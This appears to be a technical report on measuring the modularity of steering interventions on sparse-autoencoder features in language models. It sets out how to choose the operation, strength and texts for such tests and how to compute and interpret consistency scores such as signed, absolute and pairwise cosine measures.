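# Measuring the modularity of interventions on language-model internal features

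## Features, steering and what makes an intervention modular

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers can find a quantity inside the model that seems to represent a concept, such as French or politeness, turn it up or down while the model runs, and see how the output changes. Such an intervention is modular to the degree that it has the same effect in every text and leaves the model's other features and behaviours unchanged. An intervention can have either property without the other, so a test of modularity needs to measure each separately.

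### From text to next-token probabilities

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, as opposed to the weights, which it learned in training and which stay fixed. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat assistants, each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

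$$h_k = h_{k-1} + \text{attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector after layer $k$. This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. If someone adds a vector to the stream at layer 10, every later component receives it as part of its input, so interventions are easy to carry out but their effects are hard to confine.

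After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

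Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising just one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Early attempts to interpret activations looked at individual neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and researchers have since turned to other units. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The usual candidate is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, if the unit vector $\phi$ stands for French, then the projection $\phi \cdot h$ indicates how strongly French is present in the activation $h$, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should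 push the output towards French. The hypothesis is unproven, and a weaker version of it covers only some concepts. A direction that works may also be just one of several representations of the same concept. For example, finding a direction that turns refusals on and off does not show that the model represents refusal nowhere else.

Changing one feature can also affect another if their directions overlap. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of this arrangement, known as superposition. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a reading along one direction includes part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Steering along one direction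 likewise changes the readings along the others it overlaps with. If two unit vectors have an overlap (dot product) of 0.3, adding 10 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 3.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for finding feature directions without naming the concepts beforehand. An SAE is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of *VFUSE* (2026), a paper that applies SAEs to the study of virulence, with $h$ as the activation:

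$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder computes $z$, which holds one number for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ by adding up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its entry in $z$. $W_d$ has many more columns than $h$ has dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ while keeping $z$ sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero on any given input. Column $f$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction $d_f$, the vector that feature $f$ contributes when it is active.

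The main variants, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describe, differ mostly in how they achieve sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and add a penalty on the total size of $z$.
- Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is, because the penalty otherwise shrinks the strengths.
- TopK SAEs keep the K largest values for each input and zero the rest.
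- BatchTopK SAEs apply that cut across a whole batch, so that K is an average and individual inputs can use more or fewer features.
- JumpReLU SAEs leave a value unchanged above a threshold and zero it below.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

These training objectives reward reconstruction and sparsity. They have no term for what happens when someone intervenes on a feature, so good behaviour under intervention would be a by-product. The standard quality scores give little reassurance. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Korznikov and co-workers that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including some that edit activations along a feature's direction. Researchers therefore need to test whether a feature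 is suitable for intervention by intervening on it.

### Steering and its effects

Steering a feature means adding its direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_f$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The direction can come from an SAE, but another popular method is to take the average activation on texts that express a concept and subtract the average on texts that do not. Any vector added to the activations in order to steer the model is a steering vector. The effect vector $\Delta\ell = \ell' - \ell$ is the model's logits with the addition minus its logits without it, on the same text. It has one entry per vocabulary token and is specific to one context, meaning one text and one position in it.

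Two standard quantities describe such effects. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. One can apply it to the effect vectors from two contexts, or to two decoder directions to see how far they overlap. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probability distributions:

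$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they become more different. It also depends on their order. If $p$ is an even split between two tokens and $q$ is a 90–10 split, the divergence is 0.51, but swapping them gives 0.37.

Effect vectors can have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another even when the KL divergence is zero. Suppose steering adds 5 to every logit in every context. The effect vectors are long and all point in the same direction, but the probabilities don't change, so a user would notice no difference.

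### Where "modularity" comes from

The term "modular" comes from causal modelling, where a system is modular if someone can change one of its mechanisms without changing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates the idea with a gas grill. One equation makes the flame equal to the gas level times the igniter setting, and another makes the cooking of the meat equal to the flame times whether any meat is on. With the gas level at 3, the igniter on and meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To represent someone forcing the flame down to 1, the modeller replaces the flame's equation with "Flame = 1" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3.

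Each equation stands for a mechanism that can be disrupted without disrupting the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such mechanisms "autonomous" in its account of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. In a passage quoted in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher James Woodward makes this the test for having two distinct mechanisms, which "should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another". A modular intervention can still change other things, as the meat changed because it lies downstream of the flame, but the way the other parts work must stay the same. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (2025), turning on a hose wets the ground but does not affect how rain wets the ground.

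Real systems can violate the assumption. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a modeller who writes a patient's immune response as a fixed function of whether a virus is present. The immune system then adapts, which changes that function without any outside intervention.

Steering a language model does not change its weights, so in the literal sense every mechanism in the network stays as it was. The question of modularity arises when people describe the model in terms of features and treat each feature as though it had its own mechanism. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) apply the causal principle to features, which means that manipulating one feature should not substantially alter the effects of the others. They fine-tuned an SAE with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions, adapted Gemma 2 2B around it, and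 then swapped features while the model solved arithmetic problems. In one problem, a man called Mike writes letters, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. When the researchers replaced the "Mike" feature with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624.

Their theory connects this to superposition. In a simplified linear model, they bound the gap between the ideal isolated intervention and the actual one, and the part of the bound that depends on the intervention is proportional to

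$$\delta^2 \sum_{k\neq j} (d_k\cdot d_j)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the push on feature $j$. The term grows with the square of the push and with every overlap between $d_j$ and another direction. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can make the overlaps small but cannot remove them all, so some leakage is the normal condition and modularity becomes a matter of degree.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) and *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) use "modularity" in a different, graph-theoretic sense, to mean the degree to which neurons fall into groups with strong connections within groups and weak connections between groups.

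### Two axes

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, combined the two properties under the name steering modularity. This report follows that definition, with slightly different labels.

*Consistency* is how much the effects of one intervention agree in direction across contexts. Duan calls it stability and scores it by the cosine similarity between each effect vector and the average effect vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies much the same property, which it calls feature-effect consistency.

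*Collateral change* is change in features or behaviours other than the one the intervention was meant to alter. Duan counts how many of a fixed panel of later-layer features change inside the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) looks at the output instead and estimates, for each steered behaviour, how much every other behaviour shifts.

Four invented features show how the axes combine.

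| | Contained | Spreading |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | *British spelling.* In every text, steering raises "colour" over "color" and "organise" over "organize". Little else moves. | *Formal tone.* In every text, steering favours the same long, Latinate words. Each time it also stirs up features for legal language, hedging and refusal. |
| **Inconsistent** | *Repeat the last name mentioned.* Steering raises "Anna" in a text about Anna and "Omar" in a text about Omar. In each text only that name gains. | *Numbers.* In a recipe, steering raises units of measurement and makes the tone curt. In a news report it raises dates and brings in stray French. |

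The formal-tone feature has the same side effects every time, so its effect vectors agree almost perfectly. The name-repeating feature also has a single function, but its effect vectors are nearly perpendicular because "Anna" and "Omar" are different entries in the vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses the term "pointer-like" for roles whose function stays the same across contexts while the output changes. A low consistency score therefore does not always count against a feature.

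The axes are also independent because they compare different things. For a small push, Duan approximates the effect on the logits as $\alpha J(h)\, d_f$, where the matrix $J(h)$ gives the sensitivity of each logit to each direction in the residual stream when the model is in state $h$. Consistency depends on whether that product keeps its direction as $h$ varies from text to text. Collateral change depends on how many later features are sensitive to $d_f$ within a given text. If 200 later features responded to a direction identically in every context, that direction would score perfectly on consistency and very badly on collateral change.

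In Duan's experiments, choosing features that did better on either consistency or collateral change did not guarantee an improvement on the other. Duan used statistics available before any steering to rank features by how cleanly they should steer, then steered the best- and worst-ranked ones on fresh text. In the small model Pythia-70M, the top group was clearly more consistent (0.88 against 0.80), with no significant difference in collateral change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top group caused about a quarter less collateral change per unit of effect, but consistency barely differed (0.22 against 0.21). Each group had only 25 to 30 features, so the experiments could have missed small differences.

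### Efficacy is a separate question

Neither axis measures efficacy, which is whether the intervention produces the intended change. Measuring it requires a statement of what the intervention was meant to do, which the consistency score does not use. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measure efficacy directly in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. If a feature supposedly encodes references to Paris, then turning it up should produce text with more references to Paris. They score the coherence of the text separately.

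A feature can be modular and still fail this test. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of the texts that activate them most. Steering with these features instead produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B-it. If such a feature brought out the contemplative voice in every text and disturbed nothing else, it would score well on both axes but would not produce the disclaimers its label suggests.

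Weak interventions are the more common problem. An intervention too weak to do anything causes no collateral change, and because cosine similarity ignores length, its tiny effects may even have high cosine similarity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that some of its steering directions did not reliably change the behaviour they were built for. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods for controlling models and found that efficacy and side effects generally rise together as the intervention gets stronger. One of the stronger methods raised the expression of the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on other measures. A collateral score reported without an efficacy score is close to meaningless, because anyone can improve it by lowering $\alpha$.

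### Who needs the measurement

Bhalla and colleagues observe that researchers usually design methods either to understand models or to control them. Each purpose requires modularity for a different reason.

Labeling a feature "French" implies that it has one role. Measuring whether steering the feature has consistent effects across contexts tests this. If steering produces French in some contexts and mentions of Italian food in others, the label is wrong or at least too simple, even if it closely fits the texts that activate the feature.

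People who control models tend to worry more about collateral change. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering features, which caused unpredictable off-target effects and, at extreme strengths, incoherent text. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after identifying and causally validating its mechanism, so interventions still need to be checked. Results for single features also do not necessarily hold for combinations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly perpendicular features that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three together at the same strength, the model answered those tasks with placeholder text.

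## Setting up the intervention: what to change, how strongly and on which texts

The same feature can score well under one test set-up and badly under another. Before measuring anything, a tester has to decide what operation to perform, whether to apply it to one feature or several, how strongly to apply it and which texts to use.

### Adding, clamping or removing

The simplest operation adds $\alpha d_f$ to the residual stream, which gives every context the same push. Many researchers clamp the feature instead, which means setting its strength to a chosen value $c$ whatever it was before. In experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) splits the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changes one feature's value in the reconstruction, and adds the error back. Because the decoder only sums weighted directions, this amounts to

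$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength in that context before the intervention. The size of the push now depends on the context, and so can its sign. Here is what each operation does to an invented "French" feature in three texts, in multiples of $d_f$:

| Text | Strength before | Add 1 | Clamp to 5 | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | 0 | +1 | +5 | 0 |
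| Review of a French restaurant | 3 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| French news article | 9 | +1 | −4 | −9 |

Suppose the later layers respond identically in all three texts. Adding then gives a perfect consistency score of 1. Clamping pushes two texts towards French and the third away from it. The average push is +1, so the cosine similarities with the average effect are 1, 1 and −1, and the score drops to their mean, 0.33. This drop comes entirely from the operation, since the feature's effect is as consistent as before. Duan used addition to avoid these sign flips.

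The flips occur only when the clamp value lies within the feature's natural range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* typically used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum, and interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum adds between nine and ten times the maximum in every context, which is nearly the same as adding a constant.

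"Clamping" also refers to several operations. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the basic version acts only where the feature is already active, so it would not affect the English recipe. *AxBench* (2025), which adds decoder directions in its main experiments, also tests a "minimum" clamp that raises a feature below the target but never lowers one above it. The change this clamp makes cannot flip sign, but it would not affect the French article. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a clamp that needs no SAE and replaces the activation's component along the steering direction with a constant. Clamping remains common, for example in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), so readers comparing consistency scores should check which version produced them.

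The choice of token positions also matters, because a score measured with one choice may not hold for another. Duan changes only the final token's activation and reads the next-token logits there. *Don't Forget It!* intervenes at every position, so attention can also carry changes forward from earlier tokens.

### What to compare a removal with

Removing a feature means setting its strength to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does this by encoding the activation, zeroing one entry and decoding the result. The obvious comparison is with the untouched model, but that comparison mixes two changes. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e = h - \hat h$ is its error, then replacing $h$ with the reconstruction minus the feature changes the activation by

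$$(\hat h - z_f d_f) - h = -z_f d_f - e$$

Only the first term relates to the feature. If that term has length 3 and the error has length 10 at right angles to it, the total change has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the intended change. An error that varies from text to text makes the feature look inconsistent. If the errors share a component, even a feature with no effect can look consistent.

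The reconstruction error can be large enough to hide the intervention's effect. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial grammars until more than 99% of their output was valid. They then replaced the models' activations with SAE reconstructions, without changing any feature. Average validity ranged from 99.9% to zero, depending on the language and how they had built the SAE.

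An edited SAE reconstruction differs from the original activation by the reconstruction error as well as the edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* therefore runs the model twice from the SAE's output, once with the full reconstruction $\hat h$ and once with the feature removed, so the activations differ by exactly $-z_f d_f$, where $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $d_f$ is its decoder direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead adds the error back after the edit, which makes the original activation $h$ a fair baseline. Both methods make the same change, but they start from different activations, so the later layers may respond differently. Adding a decoder direction directly to the residual stream avoids the reconstruction error because it needs no reconstruction.

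Removing a feature shows what it contributes where it is active, while adding it shows what more of it would do in any text, including texts where the model would never have used it. Removal has no effect where the feature is inactive, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* excludes those contexts. The sign of a logit change also has the opposite meaning under removal, so a token whose logit rises is one the feature was suppressing.

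### One feature or a group

A concept may be spread over many features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that are active together in Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they took the five strongest features at every token in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers when their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and discarded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. They treated each remaining connected cluster as a candidate group.

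They then asked the model for the capital, currency or language of a country while zeroing one group and amplifying another. With the "China" group off and the "Nigeria" group on, a question about China's capital should get the answer "Abuja". For comparison, they repeated the test using only the single feature whose removal changed the output most. On the country questions, the success rates were:

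| What the intervention had to switch | Single feature | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 83% | 96% |
| The fact asked for | 83% | 93% |
| Both | 75% | 90% |

Groups did better than single features, but the comparison has limits. It covers only the country questions, the task on which groups did best overall. On a task about verbs, the same three kinds of switch succeeded 48%, 23% and 19% of the time with groups. Deng and colleagues also chose the country groups by hand after seeing the effects of removing them, whereas a fixed rule picked the single features. Since a group changes more features in more layers, some of its advantage may come from the larger intervention.

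These figures measure efficacy, but a group can hit its target more often and still disturb more of the model's other behavior. Removing the country and fact groups left accuracy on translation at 93% and on verbs at 100%, but removing the verb groups cut accuracy on the country questions to 73% and on translation to 64%. Features that are harmless individually can also do damage together, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three features showed, so anyone who plans to steer a group needs to score the group as a whole.

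Scoring hardly changes when the intervention is on a group of features, because an effect vector is a difference in logits whatever caused it. If all the features are in one layer, their weighted decoder directions add up to a single direction. A group that spans layers has no such direction, so predictions that need one can't be made.

### Which texts to use

The texts that activate a feature most strongly are the natural place to check its label, since the label usually came from them. But these texts tend to resemble one another. If a feature's top texts are all French menus, its effects may be similar across them because the menus are alike, and the score is weak evidence of what steering would do to a tax question.

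Random texts are closer to ordinary use, but the feature is active in few of them. In Duan's samples, the average feature was active in 0.9% to 1.7% of contexts, depending on the model. At those rates, 16 random contexts would include, on average, fewer than 0.3 where the feature is active.

Texts in which the feature is inactive are the hardest test for steering, because steering can create a combination of features there that the model never produces on its own. A poor score on these texts should concern anyone who wants to steer on arbitrary prompts. It is weaker evidence against the feature's label, which only describes what the feature does when it is active.

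A mixed set covers all three types of text but can hide differences between them. If a feature has one effect when active and a different effect when inactive, its average score will look mediocre even if its effect is perfectly consistent within each type. Reporting a score for each type alongside the average avoids this.

The texts also limit which side effects can appear. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain requests that a model would refuse, so a feature that weakens refusals could look harmless on them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses six sets of prompts for this reason, including coding problems, angry customer messages and borderline-harmful requests.

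### The design of Duan's study

Duan applied one protocol to four models, each with SAEs that other researchers had already trained. The table counts blocks (layers) from zero.

| Model | SAE type | Steering site | Site for measuring later features | Blocks between steering and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | ReLU | Input to block 8 | Input to block 10 | 4 |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | Output of block 4 | Output of block 5 | 1 |
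| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | Output of block 12 | Output of block 16 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | Output of block 16 | Output of block 20 | 15 |

For each model, Duan cut Wikipedia text from the Wikitext-103 dataset into 2,048 contexts of 48 tokens and sampled 300 features, excluding those that almost never or almost always fired. Duan tested each feature on its own set of 48 contexts: 16 in which it was most active, 16 random ones, and 16 in which it was weak or silent. In each context, Duan added the feature's decoder direction with $\alpha = 1$ at the final token. For all 14,400 combinations of feature and context per model, Duan recorded the effect vector and the change in a fixed panel of features at the later site, both relative to the unsteered run.

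The models differ in SAE type or steering depth, so differences between their results can't be attributed to a single cause. Pythia-70M has only one block after the steering site, compared with fifteen in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves little computation to make effects diverge. This may partly explain Pythia's much higher consistency scores. Duan ran one controlled comparison on Llama, changing only the size of the SAE dictionaries, from about 32,000 features to about 128,000.

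### Why the same push has different effects

For one text, everything after the steering site can be written as a function $L$ that turns the activation $h$ into logits. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(h + \alpha d_f) = L(h) + \alpha J(h)\, d_f + \text{terms of order } \alpha^2$$

Here $J(h)$, called the Jacobian, is the matrix of logit sensitivities introduced earlier. Subtracting $L(h)$ from both sides and dropping the small terms leaves the effect vector:

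$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha J(h)\, d_f$$

The same step works for a later feature $j$. If $\phi_j(h)$ is its activation, written as a function of the activation at the steering site, then

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises feature $j$ fastest. Feature $j$ therefore changes most when $d_f$ lines up with the gradient, and does not change when the two are perpendicular.

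Both formulas are linear in $\alpha$, but $J$ and $\nabla\phi_j$ still depend on $h$. If the rest of the model were linear, $J$ would be the same matrix in every context, and every feature with any effect would score a perfect 1 for consistency. Real models have nonlinear parts, so the same push can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and each unit of $\alpha$ raises that input by 0.5. In text A the input starts at 2, so a push of $\alpha = 1$ raises the output from 2 to 2.5. In text B the input starts at −2, so the same push leaves the output at zero. Normalisation also makes the effect vary between texts, because it divides the activation by its overall size and so shrinks a fixed push more when the activation is large.

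The example also shows how the approximation fails. In text B the neuron first responds when $\alpha$ passes 4, so a test at $\alpha = 1$ would miss that response. At $\alpha = 8$ the neuron's output rises by 4 in text A and by 2 in text B. Some SAE features change even more abruptly, in ways that gradients don't predict. A JumpReLU feature just below its threshold jumps from zero to at least the threshold value after a tiny push, and a TopK feature can switch off merely because another feature overtakes it.

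### How strong the push should be

The same $\alpha$ can produce pushes of different sizes if decoder directions differ in length. Within three of Duan's four dictionaries, all the sampled directions had the same length. In the fourth, for Llama, the lengths had a standard deviation of 26% of their mean, and features with longer directions tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.73). Scaling every direction to length 1 removes this difference but doesn't account for the length of the residual stream, which varies between models and layers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore multiplies each unit direction by the average length of the activation at that layer, so that $\alpha = 0.02$ means a push of 2% of the typical activation length.

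Duan's interventions were very weak. The highest average KL divergence between original and steered predictions that Duan reports for any group of features was about 0.007, in Pythia-70M. Changing the odds between two tokens from 50–50 to 56–44 produces about the same divergence. In GPT-2-small the average rounded to 0.000. The effect vectors in Pythia had lengths of 33 to 38, which works out at less than 0.2 per logit over a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

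*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which studied 67 behaviours, set its strengths by raising $\alpha$ until the text began to degenerate. It kept the widest range in which every sampled output passed two checks. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the unsteered model finds the text, could rise by at most 20%, and the text could not become too repetitive. The resulting limits ran from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.02 to 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest limit in Qwen was five times the highest in Gemma-3-4B, so no single value would have suited both models.

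It is uncertain whether scores from very weak pushes carry over to practical steering. Where the local-linear formula holds, changing $\alpha$ only rescales the effect vectors, so their cosine similarity stays the same. Duan's one check fits this, with consistency for the GPT-2 features predicted to steer cleanly at 0.603 for $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.603 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.604 for $\alpha = 2$. But collateral change, the number of later features that moved per unit of effect, rose from 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 1.71 at $\alpha = 1$. Duan counts a later feature only if it moves by more than 0.05, and more features pass that threshold under a stronger push. The check covers only a fourfold range of $\alpha$ in one small model, starting from pushes that barely altered its predictions.

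Evidence from stronger pushes is mixed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that behaviour scores changed roughly linearly with $\alpha$ within its calibrated ranges. Its tests rejected linearity for 12% to 23% of prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but allowing a curve improved the fit only slightly. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a proportional, linear response in its own data and warns that a fitted slope depends on the strengths tested. Both studies measured behaviour, so neither directly tests whether effect vectors keep their directions.

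Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give theoretical reasons to be cautious about generalising from one steering strength to another. They analyse a simplified model and check its predictions on eleven language models, using steering vectors made from average activations rather than SAE features. As $\alpha$ grows, the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall, and the peak comes at a different strength in each context. Weak steering can therefore have similar effects on two texts while stronger steering has opposite effects. They also show that the loss in general prediction quality is proportional to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small, whereas the change in the logits is proportional to $\alpha$, so a weak test makes the loss look small relative to the effect.

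At the other extreme, a very strong intervention makes the output stop depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength grows, the logits converge to values that depend only on the steering direction. Each effect vector is then the same fixed vector minus that text's original logits, so the effects may agree closely across texts and produce a high consistency score even though the output no longer depends on the input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the practical result of clamping features to about 100 times their maximum was typically nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

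A weak intervention is still a quick way to measure a feature's local behaviour and compare many features. If someone intends to use a feature, the test needs to be repeated at the working strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest $\alpha$ that avoids clear degeneration, then choosing the value below it that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss in quality within a set limit. Measuring consistency and collateral change at both that value and a weak one would show whether the scores from weak interventions hold at the working strength.

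## Scoring whether a feature's effect points the same way in every context

A consistency score reduces a feature's effect vectors, one per context, to a single number. The usual scores all use cosine similarity, but they can give very different results for the same feature, and some are positive even when the effects are unrelated.

### Four scores

Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the effect vector in context $i$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average effect vector over all $n$ contexts. Duan defines two scores that compare each effect with the average:

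$$S_{\text{signed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell}), \qquad S_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell})\right|$$

The signed score is 1 when every effect points the same way, and it falls when some effects oppose the average. The absolute score ignores minus signs, so it is also 1 when the effects lie along one line but some point in opposite directions. Suppose a feature raises "yes" over "no" in 30 contexts and has exactly the opposite effect in 18. Its absolute score is 1 because it always acts on the same choice, but its signed score is 0.25. Someone using the feature to favor "yes" would instead favor "no" in more than a third of the contexts.

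The pairwise score does without the average and compares the effects with one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses this version:

$$P = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} \cos(\Delta\ell_i, \Delta\ell_k)$$

Like the signed score, this score is lower when effects point in opposite directions. Its lowest possible value for $n$ vectors is $-1/(n-1)$, because three or more vectors cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. A low score can result from two opposed groups of effects, several unrelated groups or no pattern at all.

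Cosines ignore length, so none of these scores measures whether steering has a strong effect in one context and a negligible one in another. The coefficient of variation (CV) does, and it ignores direction. It is the standard deviation of the effect vectors' lengths divided by their mean. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* flags features whose CV exceeds 1 and illustrates why with four perfectly aligned effects of lengths 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. All three cosine scores are 1, but the CV is about 1.7 because the feature does almost nothing in three of the four contexts.

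An effect of zero length has no direction, so a tester has to drop any context where the effect is zero, and the score describes only the contexts that remain. The same paper draws no conclusion about a feature if fewer than eight contexts remain or more than 30% are dropped.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical model with only two tokens in its vocabulary, a feature's effects in three contexts average (0.67, 0.33).

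| Context | Effect | Length | Cosine to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.89 |

The signed score is 0.32, the mean of the last column. Without the minus sign, the mean would be 0.91. The pairwise score is −0.33, the mean of the cosines between A and B (0.71), A and C (−1), and B and C (−0.71). The CV is 0.28.

The feature therefore looks weak on the signed score, excellent on the absolute score and contradictory on the pairwise score, and all three results are correct. Context C lies close to the line through the average, so the absolute score is high, but it points away from both other contexts, so two of the three pairs are negative. Readers need to know which score was used to interpret a reported "consistency of 0.9".

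The average can also be misleading because Duan averages the effects at their full lengths, so one long effect can outweigh many short ones. Suppose one effect of length 10 points east and nine effects of length 1 point west. The average points east and the signed score is −0.8, even though nine of the ten effects point the same way. Scaling every effect to length 1 before averaging makes the average point west and changes the score to +0.8. The pairwise score is 0.6 with or without this scaling.

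### How the scores are linked

For effects of length 1, the signed score determines the pairwise score exactly. Write $v_i$ for the effects after scaling and $S = \sum_i v_i$ for their sum. The average points in the same direction as $S$, so the mean cosine to the average, $R$, is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{v_i\cdot S}{\|S\|} = \frac{\|S\|^2}{n\|S\|} = \frac{\|S\|}{n}$$

Statisticians call $R$ the mean resultant length. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* to describe how tightly the representations of one class of images cluster around their average direction.

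Now expand the squared length of the sum. It contains the dot product of every effect with every effect, including itself. The $n$ products of an effect with itself each equal 1, and the rest are the cosines between different effects:

$$\|S\|^2 = n + \sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k = n + n(n-1)P$$

Substituting $\|S\| = nR$ and solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

In the worked example, the three scaled effects have $R = 1/3$, so the formula gives $(3/9 - 1)/2 = -1/3$, which matches the pairwise score found above. The signed score of 0.32 differs slightly from $R$ only because it uses the unscaled average.

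With many contexts, $P$ is close to $R^2$. The same feature can therefore have a pairwise score of 0.04 and a signed score of 0.2, and a threshold set for one score does not apply to the other.

### Why unrelated effects do not score zero

Suppose the effects in $n$ contexts are all perpendicular to one another and equally long. They have no direction in common, and the pairwise score is 0. Setting $P = 0$ in the formula gives

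$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The signed score has a positive floor because the average that the tester compares each effect with includes that effect. The floor is 0.35 with 8 contexts, 0.14 with 48, and 0.06 with 256. The absolute score has the same floor here, since every effect has a positive cosine with the average. If the effects differ in length, the floor for Duan's version drops to $1/\sqrt{n(1+CV^2)}$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the lengths. The drop is small at ordinary values of CV.

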